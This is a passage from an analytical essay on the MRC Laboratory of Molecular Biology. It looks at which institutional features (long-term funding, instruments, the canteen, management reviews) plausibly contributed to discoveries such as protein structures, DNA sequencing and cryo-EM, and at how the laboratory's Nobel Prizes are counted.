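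The MRC risked little money, giving £2,550 a year for five years from October 1947 to support Perutz, Kendrew and two assistants, by Strandberg and colleagues' account. Perutz got his phases in 1953, and Watson and Crick finished their model of DNA in March of that year, so the MRC must have kept paying after the five years ended, when the unit had neither result. The dates confirm the patience that Perutz praised, but his funding came in stages, and nobody promised him support for the full 22 years that haemoglobin took. He lived on the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for most of his first decade, and then on a five-year commitment that the MRC extended.

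The mercury method of 1953 depended on Perutz's measurement of how strongly, in absolute terms, haemoglobin crystals scatter X-rays. Crystallographers already used heavy atoms to find phases in small molecules, but nobody expected one atom with about 80 electrons to make a visible difference among thousands of lighter ones. Perutz found that the scattering was surprisingly weak because the waves from the light atoms largely cancel out, so a heavy atom would show up. A biochemist at Harvard had meanwhile found that mercury attaches to haemoglobin without changing how the protein takes up oxygen, and Vernon Ingram, a chemist in the unit, prepared the mercury compound. Comparing crystals with and without the heavy atom usually leaves two possible values for each phase, and a second heavy-atom compound is used to tell which is correct.

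Kendrew then reached a detailed structure first, partly because he had picked an easier protein. In *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, Kendrew (1962) explained that he wanted a small protein that crystallised readily and that no other X-ray group was studying. His team searched the animal kingdom for good crystals and settled on sperm whale myoglobin. They tested several hundred compounds to find a few that attached a heavy atom to the protein in the right way.

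Kendrew also split the work into stages. The number of spots needed for a picture is proportional to $1/d^3$, where $d$ is the smallest distance the picture can resolve. His 1957 picture used 400 spots and resolved 6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), enough to follow most of the folded chain. Resolving 2 ångströms should take 27 times as many spots, and his 1959 picture used nearly 10,000. To get the phases of these spots, the team measured about a quarter of a million spots on film.

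No one could have done these sums by hand in a reasonable time. The 1957 calculation took 70 minutes on EDSAC I, one of the few electronic computers in the world, and the 1959 one took about 12 hours on its successor. Both machines belonged to the university's Mathematical Laboratory. Kendrew believed his were the first crystallographic calculations on any electronic computer. He also had help from Allen Edmundson, a graduate student at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, who was working out the order of the amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain. The two men used each other's results to correct their own.

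The project had purpose-built instruments and patient funders, and its leaders chose their own problem. It had no canteen, but people still talked over coffee. Strandberg, who came from Sweden in 1958 and shared a small office in the hut with three other postdocs, remembered Crick leading the conversation at the eleven o'clock break. The project was at best partly free from teaching, because Perutz had by then received his university lectureship.

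Very long projects in protein crystallography evidently did not require a separate institute. Dorothy Hodgkin began X-ray work on insulin at Oxford in the 1930s and solved its structure in 1969. Blundell, who joined her group in the 1960s, says the work took 35 years (*Protein crystallography and drug discovery*, 2017). Hodgkin worked in a university department, and drug companies supplied the insulin.

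### The double helix, 1951 to 1953

A DNA molecule consists of two chains wound round each other. Each chain carries a sequence of four chemical units, called bases, and each base pairs with only one of the others, so the sequence of one chain determines the sequence of the other. This suggested at once how a cell could copy its genes.

Long-term funding had little direct role in the discovery of DNA's structure, because the work took about a year and a half and much of that was a forced break. According to Doty (2004), in *The DNA Story, Part III*, Watson arrived in October 1951, and he and Crick soon built a model with three chains. Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins of King's College London showed that it was wrong. Bragg and John Randall, who ran the King's group, then agreed that Cambridge should stop working on DNA. Watson and Crick resumed early in 1953, after Pauling published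 an incorrect structure, and they had the right one by 7 March. For about a year, then, they did not have the freedom the unit was famous for, on what became its most famous problem.

They also needed other people's data. Franklin had described her measurements in a report for the MRC committee that oversaw the King's unit. Perutz sat on that committee, and in mid-February he gave his copy to Crick. The report included the symmetry of the DNA crystals. Crick knew from his work on proteins that this symmetry meant the two chains must run in opposite directions, which Franklin and Wilkins had missed. According to Chemistry World's account of research by Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort, Crick considered the report far more important than the well-known X-ray photograph that Wilkins had shown to Watson. In a 1954 paper, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind Franklin’s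 contributions* (2023), Crick and Watson wrote that without Franklin's data their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible". They also relied on chemists. Erwin Chargaff had found that certain bases occur in equal amounts, and *The discovery of hydrogen bonds in DNA* credits a group at Nottingham with discovering the bonds that hold the base pairs together.

The MRC funded the units at both King's and Cambridge, and both worked on DNA in the same years, so MRC money can't explain why Cambridge found its structure first. Doty blames Randall's management. Randall had written to Franklin that Wilkins was withdrawing from DNA work and that she would take over, but he never told Wilkins. Franklin and Wilkins then worked in isolation from each other, in a unit that Doty describes as secretive and lacking in strategy.

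I would not put too much weight on Doty's managerial explanation, because he had worked with the Cambridge unit himself and he also gives two scientific reasons: the King's group didn't build models in earnest, and it missed what the crystal symmetry implied. But Crick understood the symmetry because he was a doctoral student in a group that studied protein crystals. He benefited from working alongside people who used related methods on different problems, nine years before the laboratory had its canteen.

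### Sanger's two kinds of sequence

Proteins and DNA are both chains of smaller units, and Sanger found ways to read the order of those units. By about 1955, working in the university's biochemistry department, he had read insulin, the first protein to be sequenced. In 1977, at the LMB, he published the sequence of a virus's DNA, which was 5,375 units long.

Sanger (1988), in *Sequences, Sequences, and Sequences*, wrote that he started working on insulin in 1943 because his professor, A. C. Chibnall, suggested that he identify the amino acids at the ends of its chains. For years, he did not intend to read the whole chain. He rejected the romantic picture of a lone scientist who decided to solve insulin against everyone's advice. Chibnall's group studied insulin because it was medically important and one of the few proteins that they could buy in pure form. Nobody knew then that it was also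 unusually small.

Sanger's working conditions were modest. For part of the time his laboratory was in a basement next to the experimental rats. A chemist in a nearby laboratory gave him the reagent that made his first method work, and the separation techniques came from Martin and his colleagues. But he had time, because his personal support was secure. A Beit fellowship paid him from 1944 to 1951, and then the MRC put him on its staff while he stayed in the university. He had this support in an ordinary department for more than a decade before the LMB opened.

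Job security mattered most when research went badly. During what he called his "lean years" after his work on insulin, Sanger tried a new way to find the order of the amino acids in a whole protein. He planned to make twenty samples of the protein, each with a different amino acid made radioactive, cut them all into fragments, and work out the order from the darkness of the bands that the fragments left on film. It did not work. He wrote that he could make such attempts because he had a permanent MRC post and did not have to publish regularly, and that he felt some duty to try what few others could. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that he had not had to write reports to justify his existence.

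The historian Lara Marks offers another explanation, that winning a Nobel Prize at 40 freed Sanger from having to prove himself. Both explanations are probably right, but the lean years began around 1955 and he didn't win the prize until 1958, whereas he had a permanent post throughout.

Sanger thought the failed scheme had been worthwhile because it resembled his later method for DNA. DNA was harder to read in one respect because, as *The sequence of sequencers* explains, its molecules were much longer than proteins and had fewer kinds of unit, which were more alike. In the method Sanger's group developed around 1975, an enzyme copies the DNA, and a small dose of defective units stops the copying at random places. Sorting the copies by length then gives the order, again from bands on film, without chemical analysis of each fragment.

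Sanger credited the people around him at the LMB with helping to turn him towards nucleic acids (DNA and its relative RNA). He had previously sat through conference talks on them waiting for the protein talks to resume. At the LMB, John Smith, its nucleic acid expert, advised him freely, and Crick was always around talking about DNA. In an interview quoted by the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, Sanger said he felt "a lot of pressure" to take up DNA and found this useful. The move to the new laboratory probably strengthened an interest that had already begun. In *Frederick Sanger*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he wrote in 1980 that he soon became interested in nucleic acids in the atmosphere of the new laboratory, but in a 2005 addendum he put the change at around 1960, two years before the move.

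Sanger also remembered similar conversation in both places. People in the biochemistry department were "forever talking about biochemistry", even though it had no canteen. He enjoyed the space in the new laboratory at first, but thought the work went better once it was overcrowded.

Other institutions also made progress on sequencing nucleic acids. Robert Holley's group in the United States had sequenced the first one, a small RNA. Walter Gilbert of Harvard developed a different way to read DNA and shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Sanger.

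### Monoclonal antibodies and the worm

The body makes a mixture of many different antibodies, the proteins that recognise germs and other foreign substances. In 1975 César Milstein and Georges Köhler found how to make unlimited amounts of a single antibody. They fused an antibody-producing cell from a mouse with a tumour cell. The resulting cell kept dividing and making the same antibody. Doctors now use such antibodies as drugs and in diagnostic tests.

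Milstein had worked down the corridor from Sanger before the move to the LMB, when both studied enzymes, and he came back from Argentina to join Sanger's division soon after the laboratory opened. By 1975 all five features had been in place for over a decade, so the date isn't evidence for any one of them over the others. The mechanical workshop is an unlikely cause, because the experiment needed cell cultures and not a new machine.

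The follow-up to this work involved a little steering. Pelham (2013), then the LMB's director, recounts in *Building for the future* that when Greg Winter was up for tenure, Sanger suggested he would fit the division better if he applied his protein engineering to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter went on to make mouse antibodies more like human ones, so they worked better as medicines. Pelham dates the suggestion to the mid-1980s, but Sanger retired in 1983, so it was presumably somewhat earlier.

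The worm programme was a longer-term project. Brenner wanted to know how genes build an animal and its nervous system, and he chose a worm small enough that his group could account for every cell. He published the worm's basic genetics in 1974, eleven years after his letter to Perutz. In 1986 he, John White and others published a map of its nervous system. Meanwhile, Sulston and colleagues traced how the fertilised egg divides to produce each cell of the adult.

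Pelham uses the worm's nervous system as an example of a goal that can take over twenty years, and a series of short grants probably would not have paid for the first decade. Brenner also had the freedom to start, but he was already a leader in the field in 1963. His case is evidence of how the MRC treated a proven scientist, and much weaker evidence of whether it would have backed an unknown one in the same way. As for instruments, the microscope that Freedman and Pickvance suggested already existed.

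### From bacteriorhodopsin to electron cryo-microscopy

Many proteins sit in cell membranes and are hard to crystallise, so X-ray crystallographers struggle to determine their structures. Electron microscopes offer another way to see molecules, but the electron beam destroys them. In electron cryo-microscopy, researchers freeze the molecules in a thin layer of ice, take many faint pictures, and combine them by computer into a three-dimensional structure.

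Richard Henderson began using electron microscopy to study protein structure in the 1970s with bacteriorhodopsin, a membrane protein from a microbe that lives in very salty water. He and Nigel Unwin published a rough three-dimensional map in 1975, and Henderson and colleagues published an atomic model in 1990. He then spent more than two decades helping to make electron cryo-microscopy work for molecules that don't form crystals. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2017 for developing the method with Jacques Dubochet and Joachim Frank, who had worked on other parts of it elsewhere.

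Pelham described the final stretch in FEBS Network's *The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB)*, written in 2018 as he prepared to step down. He recalled that success had seemed "pretty remote" ten years earlier, and that the key work came only in the last few years. It took physicists, programmers and biologists working together. He also believed it would have been impossible without the new building the LMB had moved into five years before. The architects had put the heavy air-handling plant in separate towers, which keeps vibration that would blur electron microscope images away from the laboratories. Pelham had overseen the £212 million building, so he had reason to think well of it, but this is one case in which a building's engineering plausibly contributed to a discovery.

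A well-informed funder could see partial progress in Henderson's, Perutz's and Kendrew's projects long before the final success. Henderson's forty years look like the best argument for patience after haemoglobin, but he had the map after a few years and the atomic model after about twenty. Perutz could report facts about haemoglobin's overall form before he could solve its structure, and Kendrew planned his work in stages so that the first would test the method.

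### Ramakrishnan and the ribosome

The ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. It is far larger than haemoglobin, and for a long time few people thought anyone could get an atomic picture of it. Venki Ramakrishnan had already made good progress in the United States when he moved to the LMB in 1999. Pelham explains that Ramakrishnan moved for the long-term support and relative security he felt such an ambitious problem needed.

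Ramakrishnan moved to the LMB for long-term security, but he needed only about a year and a half of it before his group published a detailed structure of the ribosome's smaller part in September 2000. The security may still have mattered, because a scientist who can survive failure will take on riskier work. But in this case core funding helped largely because it attracted someone who was already close to success.

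Ramakrishnan shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Ada Yonath of the Weizmann Institute in Israel and Thomas Steitz of Yale, who solved ribosome structures at about the same time in institutions that were organised differently. Pelham noted that by 2018 one of Ramakrishnan's postdocs had solved the structure of a mammal's ribosome by electron cryo-microscopy, with one day of data collection and a few weeks of computing.

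### Discoveries against features

In the table below, "used" means that a participant's account or the record of the work links the feature to the result, and "there" means only that the feature existed at the time.

| Discovery | Where and when | Small group, own choice of problem | Workshops and special instruments | Canteen | Long-term money | No teaching duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
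| Haemoglobin and myoglobin | Cavendish, 1937–59 | Used | Used | Absent | Used, in instalments | Partly |
| Double helix | Cavendish, 1951–53 | Partly: Bragg stopped the work for a time | Used for metal models | Absent | There, but the work was short | There |
| Insulin sequence | University biochemistry, 1943–55 | Partly: the professor suggested the start | No clear use | Absent | Used: fellowship, then MRC post | Used |
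| DNA sequencing | LMB, 1962–77 | Used | There | There | Used | Used |
| Monoclonal antibodies | LMB, 1975 | There | There | There | There | There |
| The worm | LMB, 1963–86 | Used | There | There | Used | There |
| Electron cryo-microscopy | LMB, 1970s–2010s | Used | Used | There | Used | There |
| Ribosome | LMB, 1999–2000, after work in the US | There | There | There | Used to recruit him | There |

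Long-term funding is the most common factor, linked to six of the eight discoveries. The double helix was found quickly enough not to need it. The funding took different forms. Perutz had renewed grants, Sanger had a fellowship and then a permanent post, and Henderson had core funding. The cases therefore support the claim that research needs continued funding through years with few results, but not that a block grant to an institute is the only or best way to provide it.

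Many of the discoveries also involved building instruments, but mainly in structural work. I think developing new methods was the more general pattern. Perutz, Sanger, Milstein and Henderson each worked out a technique that many others then used, and only some of those techniques needed an engineer. A founder who wants to apply this should ask what stops people in the new field from seeing the answer, and pay for whatever would remove that obstacle. In Cambridge in the 1950s, researchers sometimes needed an X-ray tube and sometimes a computer that belonged to another department.

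The evidence is weakest for the canteen. Three of the eight discoveries were made before it opened, and the other five were made while it was open but have no clear link to it. Conversation between people with different expertise did lead to specific results, such as Crick's interpretation of the symmetry of DNA and Sanger's move towards nucleic acids. But people at the Cavendish and in the biochemistry department had those conversations without a canteen. A laboratory of several hundred people may need one to keep up a habit that comes naturally to a small group in a hut, though these cases can't show whether it does.

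The governing board and the 1962 building were partly results of the laboratory's success, since both followed the successes of 1957. Sanger wrote that his first Nobel Prize got him better facilities and, more importantly, excellent colleagues. Some of what visitors later admired at the LMB was therefore a reward for earlier discoveries, and an institute that copies the board and the building is copying what the LMB had after it succeeded.

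The standard list of features also leaves out access to a large university and to other laboratories, on which the LMB's founders relied heavily. Without EDSAC, Franklin's measurements, Martin's chromatography or Edmundson's sequence, at least some of the early work would have taken much longer.

### The missing failures

All eight cases are successes, so the table, like the recollections, can't show how often long-term funding leads to a discovery. It would look the same whether six of ten long projects backed by the MRC had succeeded or six of a hundred. At the first rate, long-term funding was an excellent investment. At the second, it may still have been a good one, but a founder with money for only three projects should expect none to succeed.

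The histories do contain failures, but these were dead ends in the careers of people who went on to win Nobel Prizes. Perutz called Kendrew's first project, a comparison of haemoglobin from adult and foetal sheep, "grossly premature", and Kendrew gave it up for myoglobin. Sanger spent a long time on his twenty-sample scheme, and his assistant, Biddy Segall, who did much of the work, never got her name on a paper. Bragg stopped the DNA work in 1951 or soon after, and it might not have resumed if Pauling hadn't alarmed everyone a year later.

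A fair test would need a list of every group that the MRC supported at the LMB for, say, ten years or more, with each group's aims, cost and findings, and whether it was closed. The most likely source is the records of the five-year reviews, at least for the decades when the laboratory had these reviews.

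## What management records show, and what changed after Perutz

Gebel, Velu and Vidal-Puig read records of this kind for their 2024 study, including outside assessments of the LMB and records of board and management meetings. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) presents the study as the first complete historical analysis of the LMB. Their universities' summaries don't count the projects that reviews ended, so they can't supply the missing failures. They do describe how the laboratory's managers made decisions, which the recollections mostly leave out.

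### Reviews, equipment and promotion

King's College London describes a "fail fast" approach, in which the LMB reviews projects every five years and can end them. Because teams are small, it can quickly move people to other work. Five years is short compared with the laboratory's longest projects. Perutz's haemoglobin project would have come up for review three times before he found a way to get the phases, and a committee that insisted on a structure would have stopped him.

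Much therefore depends on what the reviewers look for. According to *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, from the University of Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing (IfM), where Velu works, the LMB values the long-term potential of people and groups more than publication targets and citation counts. It sets no strict publication target for tenure, and it judges a team partly by whether other teams in the institute adopt its tools. That measure suits a laboratory whose main successes were often new methods, but the double helix would have counted for less because it was an idea rather than a tool.

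How often the reviews close a group also matters. If they close one in five, they are a serious filter, and the LMB's scientists have less security than Perutz's essay suggests. If they close almost none, their main effect is probably that people work harder before each review. A founder who copied the rule without knowing how often it closes groups could end up with a very different laboratory.

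Gebel and colleagues found that managers encourage groups to share equipment when they ask for money, before anyone buys an instrument. Each group can request equipment, but management gives priority to requests that overlap, so a group leader who wants an expensive microscope has a reason to find neighbours who need one too. The executive committee funds major new technology centrally, and the groups make their own decisions about other scientific resources. Gebel and colleagues think that shared instruments lead people to new questions, which then require new instruments. This is plausible, but IfM gives no example of a discovery that began with a shared request.

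Pelham, who directed the LMB until 2018, described another incentive to cooperate. No group has a rigid budget of its own, and the MRC's next five-year award depends on how the whole laboratory performs. He concluded that everyone benefits when colleagues do well. This is a weak incentive for any one group. The LMB has about 55 groups, so if one group's help to another brought in an extra £1 million, the helper's average share would be about £18,000, possibly years later. I think pooled money encourages cooperation mainly by removing a reason not to help, since groups that compete for the same grants can lose out when a colleague succeeds.

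The study also credits promotion from within, despite the common worry that it makes institutes inbred. One advantage is that colleagues who have watched somebody work for years know more than a hiring committee with a CV and a few letters. But "promotion from within" could mean making the LMB's own postdocs group leaders, or it could mean giving tenure to group leaders who came from elsewhere when they were young. The second is ordinary practice in many universities and would explain little. Pelham wrote that most recruits are young scientists just starting a group, which fits either reading.

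Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs* (2024) traces the study to coursework on the LMB's strategy that Vidal-Puig, a Cambridge medical professor, wrote about a decade earlier for Velu's Executive MBA course. The school argues that combining science with management allowed an unbiased analysis, since eminent scientists had written most earlier accounts of such institutes. The authors had some distance from molecular biology, but they started from the idea that strategy matters. Their statement in *Nature* that "none of these discoveries was serendipitous" goes too far. Watson and Crick went back to DNA after a rival published a mistake, and Pelham himself listed the chance to exploit serendipity among the benefits of central funding.

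### The MRC's files and postwar politics

For *Designs for Life* (2002), de Chadarevian used another set of records, including private papers, interviews and MRC files less than thirty years old, which she had special permission to read. She distinguishes her work from attempts to find the institutional conditions for successful science, because she thinks people attribute success afterwards, for reasons that depend on their time. She therefore doesn't rank the LMB's features, but she shows where some of them came from.

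Freedom from teaching is the clearest case. The LMB's scientists escaped compulsory teaching because the university had no room for them, not because anyone had decided that researchers shouldn't teach. After the war the University of Cambridge, unlike Oxford, voted to limit its growth. Committees representing all the faculties and colleges made its decisions, so a project that belonged to no single department had few defenders. Bragg left for London in 1953. *Putting double helix in its place* (2003), a Times Higher Education review of the book, reports that his successor, Nevill Mott, pointed out that the unit was not doing physics and that he wanted its space for physicists. The university offered a site for a hut if the MRC paid for it. Perutz's group planned an independent laboratory only after failing to find another place in the university.

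The mix of disciplines also mattered politically. Perutz remembered Sanger as the biochemist his unit lacked, and De Chadarevian describes Sanger's group as crucial allies in the campaign for a new building. The plan also needed a new name. The unit adopted "molecular biology" in 1957, when "biophysics", which had attracted money after the war, was losing its appeal. De Chadarevian found that the double helix played only a minor part in these negotiations.

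Features that arose by accident may still have contributed to the LMB's success, but their origin should make a founder less confident that Perutz had weighed the alternatives. Separation from the university also had a drawback. The LMB so dominated molecular biology in Britain that by 1975 an MRC subcommittee was looking into why the subject had not become established in universities.

De Chadarevian explains the MRC's generosity more fully than Perutz, who credited Himsworth's judgement. In the early and mid-1960s Britain's civil science budget grew by an average of 13.5% a year after inflation, fast enough to double in about five and a half years, so Himsworth could support a risky laboratory without taking much from anyone else. The United States also helped to staff the laboratory. Many of the American postdocs whom Brenner praised came on fellowships, and the number of fellowships rose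 sharply after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

The scientists lobbied for this support. In the 1960s they used political connections, many from the war, to get molecular biology onto the government's agenda, and used fears of a "brain drain" to America to argue for more money. Perutz's essay gives little sense of this lobbying.

The MRC also interfered at least once, and may have done some damage. In 1948 it refused to let Perutz take up a Rockefeller fellowship to visit American laboratories, partly because it wanted British science to be self-reliant. Perutz later claimed that he might have learned from Pauling on such a visit that the bond between amino acids is flat. Without that fact, the Cambridge group published a chemically wrong structure for the protein chain, and Pauling then found the right one.

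These archives also have gaps. De Chadarevian found few files on equipment purchases among the MRC's records of the LMB, so it would be hard to tell from those records how early the laboratory began to favour shared requests. She also had far more institutional papers than personal ones, which she thought might have led her to concentrate on policy. The same caution applies to Gebel and colleagues, because board records contain what boards decided, and anyone who relies on them will tend to find that management was important.

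### Whether the two pictures describe different periods

Perutz wrote that the governing board never directed research, whereas Gebel and colleagues describe managers who review projects, end some, and use equipment money to bring groups together. The university summaries don't date these practices. Some of the practices clearly belong to the later laboratory, because Perutz's governing board was not called an executive committee and the LMB of the 1960s had no formal tenure track like today's.

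But period explains only part of the difference between the two accounts. The old LMB already had the visiting committees that Brenner remembered, and the MRC's first award to Perutz's unit ran for only five years. Perutz also decided whom to keep, which instruments to build and who sat near whom. In 2013 Pelham repeated the old principle almost unchanged, writing that the best way to make breakthroughs is to hire the brightest scientists and let them decide what to do. Both accounts mostly fit a laboratory whose leaders control hiring, space and equipment and let the groups choose their research questions.

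The leaders could also influence those questions without giving orders. Sanger made his suggestion to Winter when Winter was up for tenure, which is when a young scientist has most reason to listen. Pelham recalled that as a young group leader he mostly wanted "intimidating intellectuals" to take him seriously, and that they took an alarmingly close interest in his work. People who felt free at the LMB may also have been under considerable pressure.

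The funder seems to have become more explicit about the direction of research. The laboratory's *LMB has been awarded £49m to study the human brain* (2012) breaks down the MRC's award of almost £170 million for 2012 to 2017. The award included £49 million, more than a quarter, for the biology of the brain, as well as money for more work on ageing and for a new centre for chemical and synthetic biology. Pelham wrote that the laboratory had considerable flexibility within an agreed strategy. Perutz's essay describes no comparable division of the money by topic under Himsworth.

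The change probably began before Perutz stepped down in 1979. De Chadarevian traces new government policies to the early 1970s and budget cuts to the mid-1970s recession. The failure to patent Milstein and Köhler's method for making monoclonal antibodies later became a scandal, and Thatcher's government pushed for more commercial use of research. De Chadarevian's book largely stops in the late 1970s, so we have no history of comparable depth of the decades when the newer management practices took shape.

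### A larger laboratory with a director

The LMB opened with about sixty researchers, counting students and visitors. When Jan Löwe became director in 2018, Manufacturing Chemist's *New director for the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* put the staff at more than 700. The laboratory's *Recruitment* page gives over 600, of whom about 420 do research. The difference may come from who was counted, but either way the LMB has several times as many researchers as it had when it opened.

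The groups stayed small. According to the laboratory's *Research Groups* page, most group leaders supervise four to eight people, and the 420 researchers are divided among about 55 groups, an average of fewer than eight each. So the LMB grew by adding groups rather than enlarging successful ones, and it presumably had to turn down some eminent people who wanted much larger teams.

Brenner took over from Perutz in 1979 with the title of director, and the LMB has had directors ever since. The change was smaller than it sounds, because most members of Perutz's board also led divisions, and Pelham explained that the director makes strategic choices together with the heads of the four divisions. But the director now ranks above the other leaders, and the laboratory has a chief operating officer, who arrived in 2015.

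The planners of the 2013 building tried to keep features of the 1962 one. The new building is twice as large and, according to the laboratory's *About the Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, has space for up to 440 scientists. The planners designed it from the benches outwards. They put shared equipment rooms across the corridor from the laboratories so that people would bump into each other, and they gave each corridor the same density of scientists as before. They also kept the workshops and a rooftop restaurant.

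The managers evidently believed that crowding and chance meetings were worth paying for, though their belief isn't evidence of an effect. The canteen habit, at least, survived the move. Löwe told Lab Manager, in *Innovative Design Key to World-Renowned Facility's Success*, that some of the most successful scientists spend so much time chatting in the restaurant that outsiders would find it alarming.

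Pelham thought the most important difference between the LMB and a university department was how it was funded. In 2013 the MRC provided more than 80% of its money, in five-year blocks. He argued that institutes that depend on grants to cover their overheads can't be as flexible, and may struggle when the grants stop. By 2018 the core budget was about £190 million over five years, about 12% more than for 2012 to 2017, though inflation would have absorbed much of the increase. No comparable figure for the years since 2022 seems to be public. The laboratory still describes its MRC funding as a single budget, fixed for five years at a time.

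Individual scientists are reviewed on a different schedule. According to the laboratory's *Group Leaders* page, new group leaders get six years before a tenure decision, and an outside committee reviews tenured leaders every seven years. Samarasinghe (2023), in *Impacts arising from MRC supported institutes and major investments*, reports that the MRC and its partners review whole institutes every five to seven years. In 2018 Pelham wrote for FEBS Network of "very extensive reviews every five years". Either the interval for individuals has since grown or he meant the review of the laboratory. A founder who copies the "five-year review" would be reviewing tenured scientists more often than the LMB now does.

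### Which features lapsed

By 2018 the LMB had lost quite a few things that people once admired:

- a chairman who was formally no more than the equal of his colleagues;
- a staff small enough for everyone to know everyone;
- a single administrator;
- a direct line to an MRC secretary who negotiated with the Treasury;
- a field with few competitors;
- relative indifference to commerce, since the laboratory now counts more than £700 million of commercial income from its discoveries.

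The LMB still made important discoveries. Prize dates are a poor guide to when work was done, since Michael Levitt shared a 2013 Nobel Prize for work he did at the LMB in the late 1960s and early 1970s. But Winter's engineered antibodies, Walker's structure of the ATP-making enzyme, Ramakrishnan's structure of the ribosome and the decisive improvements in electron cryo-microscopy all came after Perutz gave up the chair. Once established, the LMB could evidently do without a chairman and a tiny office.

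In its early years, the LMB may still have needed the practices it later dropped. Pelham thought the founders' culture was much easier to maintain than to create, and if he was right, a new institute can't safely leave them all out. Winter, Walker and Henderson had also all come to the LMB while Perutz was chairman, so some of the later success was a delayed result of earlier recruitment. Only Ramakrishnan's work clearly depended on a scientist whom a later director attracted.

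It is too early to judge the newest group leaders. Samarasinghe describes a bacterium, reported in 2019, whose entire genome LMB researchers redesigned and built, and a 2023 map of all 3,016 neurons in a fly larva's brain. Both results are impressive, but Samarasinghe, who works for the MRC, chose them to illustrate the impact of its spending, so they don't show how often the LMB's projects succeed.

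The LMB has kept all five features on the conventional list, so we can't tell from its later history which of them it could do without. If it had closed its canteen in 1985 and carried on as before, we would have some evidence of how much the canteen mattered. The later history does cast doubt on several features that are not on the list.

### The upheaval of 2026

Core funding is the feature most exposed to change. In 2018 the MRC became part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which combines Britain's research councils. Times Higher Education's *Three UK research councils suspend funding opportunities* (2026) reported that the MRC had stopped taking applications for several of its main grants in late December 2025, with no date for reopening them. These included grants for new investigators and for projects that researchers propose themselves.

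UKRI called this a period of transition after a record four-year settlement. It was reorganising its spending around curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for innovative companies. The head of its physics and astronomy council called the reform an intentional move towards a more "programmatic and outcomes-focused model", which differs from Himsworth's approach. In February 2026 the Royal Society of Biology (2026) and its partner organisations wrote to UKRI's chief executive expressing "grave concern" about the pause.

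No effect on the LMB itself seems to be publicly documented. Neither Times Higher Education nor the Biochemical Society's *Bioscience societies respond to UKRI funding changes* (2026) mentions one. The paused schemes fund people who apply for grants, which the LMB's group leaders don't have to do. In *Curious about how life works?*, the laboratory advertised for two new group leaders, with a deadline of 30 November 2026, and promised them long-term support. This suggests that its managers expected to have the money for them, though the advertisement doesn't prove that it had been budgeted.

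Core funding protects the LMB from a pause in grants, but a single funding decision could remove most of its income at once. That rarely happens to an institute with fifty grants from ten funders. The LMB's 2018 budget of about £38 million a year would be roughly 6% of the MRC's £602 million core budget for 2025–26, which is large enough to attract scrutiny when money is short. If the five-year cycle that began in 2012 has continued, the current award ends in 2027, and the MRC will have to set the next one under UKRI's new system.

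## What prize counts and comparisons between institutes show

People who present the LMB as a model usually start with its Nobel Prizes, but published totals range from eight to sixteen. Writers mostly agree about who won, but some count prizes and others count people, and they differ on which work to credit to the laboratory.

### Counting the prizes

The laboratory's *LMB Nobel Facts* lists twelve prizes shared among sixteen people, from Sanger's in 1958 to Winter's in 2018. Because Sanger won twice, they received seventeen awards. Some figures that look like mistakes are counts of awards. In 2009 a journalist, whom the laboratory quotes in *Cambridge Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, wrote that the Nobel judges had honoured one of its members "for the 14th time". Thirteen people had shared nine prizes by then, and counting Sanger twice gives fourteen awards.

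| Who counted, and when | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Connor, October 2002 | Twelve laureates, "at least 13 Nobels" | People, then awards; the same winners make eight prizes |
| Pelham, May 2013 | Nine prizes, 13 scientists | Prizes and people, up to Ramakrishnan in 2009 |
| Pelham for FEBS Network, 2018 | 15 laureates | People, now with Levitt and Henderson but not yet Winter |
| The LMB, since October 2018 | Twelve prizes, 16 people | Prizes and people, with Winter |

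Janelia counts prizes by the date of the work and credits the LMB with eight for discoveries made between 1950 and 1980. That figure may come from the eight prizes the LMB had won by 2002, but one of those was Walker's, for a structure he solved after 1980. Excluding his prize leaves seven, and Levitt's 2013 prize brings the total back to eight because he did the work in the late 1960s and the 1970s.

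The total also depends on where the scientists did the work. On its home page, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology claims twelve prizes for work by LMB scientists. One was for sequencing insulin, which Sanger did in the university's biochemistry department, so only eleven were for work at the LMB or the unit it grew from. Leaving out work finished before the 1962 building opened cuts the total to nine. Counting only prizes with a winner who still worked at the LMB when the prize was announced also gives nine, but that count includes the two prizes of 1962 and excludes those of 2002 and 2013.

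Counting people involves even finer judgements. Technology Networks' *MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology Alumni Awarded Nobel Prize for Chemistry* describes how Levitt and Arieh Warshel overcame the last obstacles to simulating chemical reactions while both were at the LMB in the mid-1970s. They shared the 2013 prize with Martin Karplus. The laboratory counts Levitt among its sixteen laureates but lists Warshel, a visitor, separately among its alumni.

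These choices can reverse a ranking. Schlagberger, Bornmann and Bauer (2016), in *At what institutions did Nobel laureates do their prize-winning work?*, traced the careers of all 155 people who won science Nobels from 1994 to 2014. Ranked by where laureates did the work, the University of Cambridge came first with eight, but fewer than three laureates were there when they won. Stanford had the most laureates at the time of the award, with ten, but fewer than three had done the work there. A university can evidently raise its count by hiring people who have already made their discoveries.

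The LMB does not appear among the institutions with three or more laureates in that study, although by the LMB's own count six of its scientists won prizes in those years. Schlagberger and colleagues probably credited most of these scientists' work to the University of Cambridge. If so, Cambridge's first place may be due largely to a laboratory that the university did not run.

A comparison within the MRC is more useful, because it holds the funder and the country roughly constant. In October 2018 Cambridge Network, a regional business network, put the total for all MRC-funded scientists at 24 prizes. The LMB has half of them, on a recent budget of perhaps 6% of the council's, so the MRC's money alone can't explain the record. But the MRC did not assign scientists to its units at random, and an ambitious young crystallographer had good reason to prefer the LMB.

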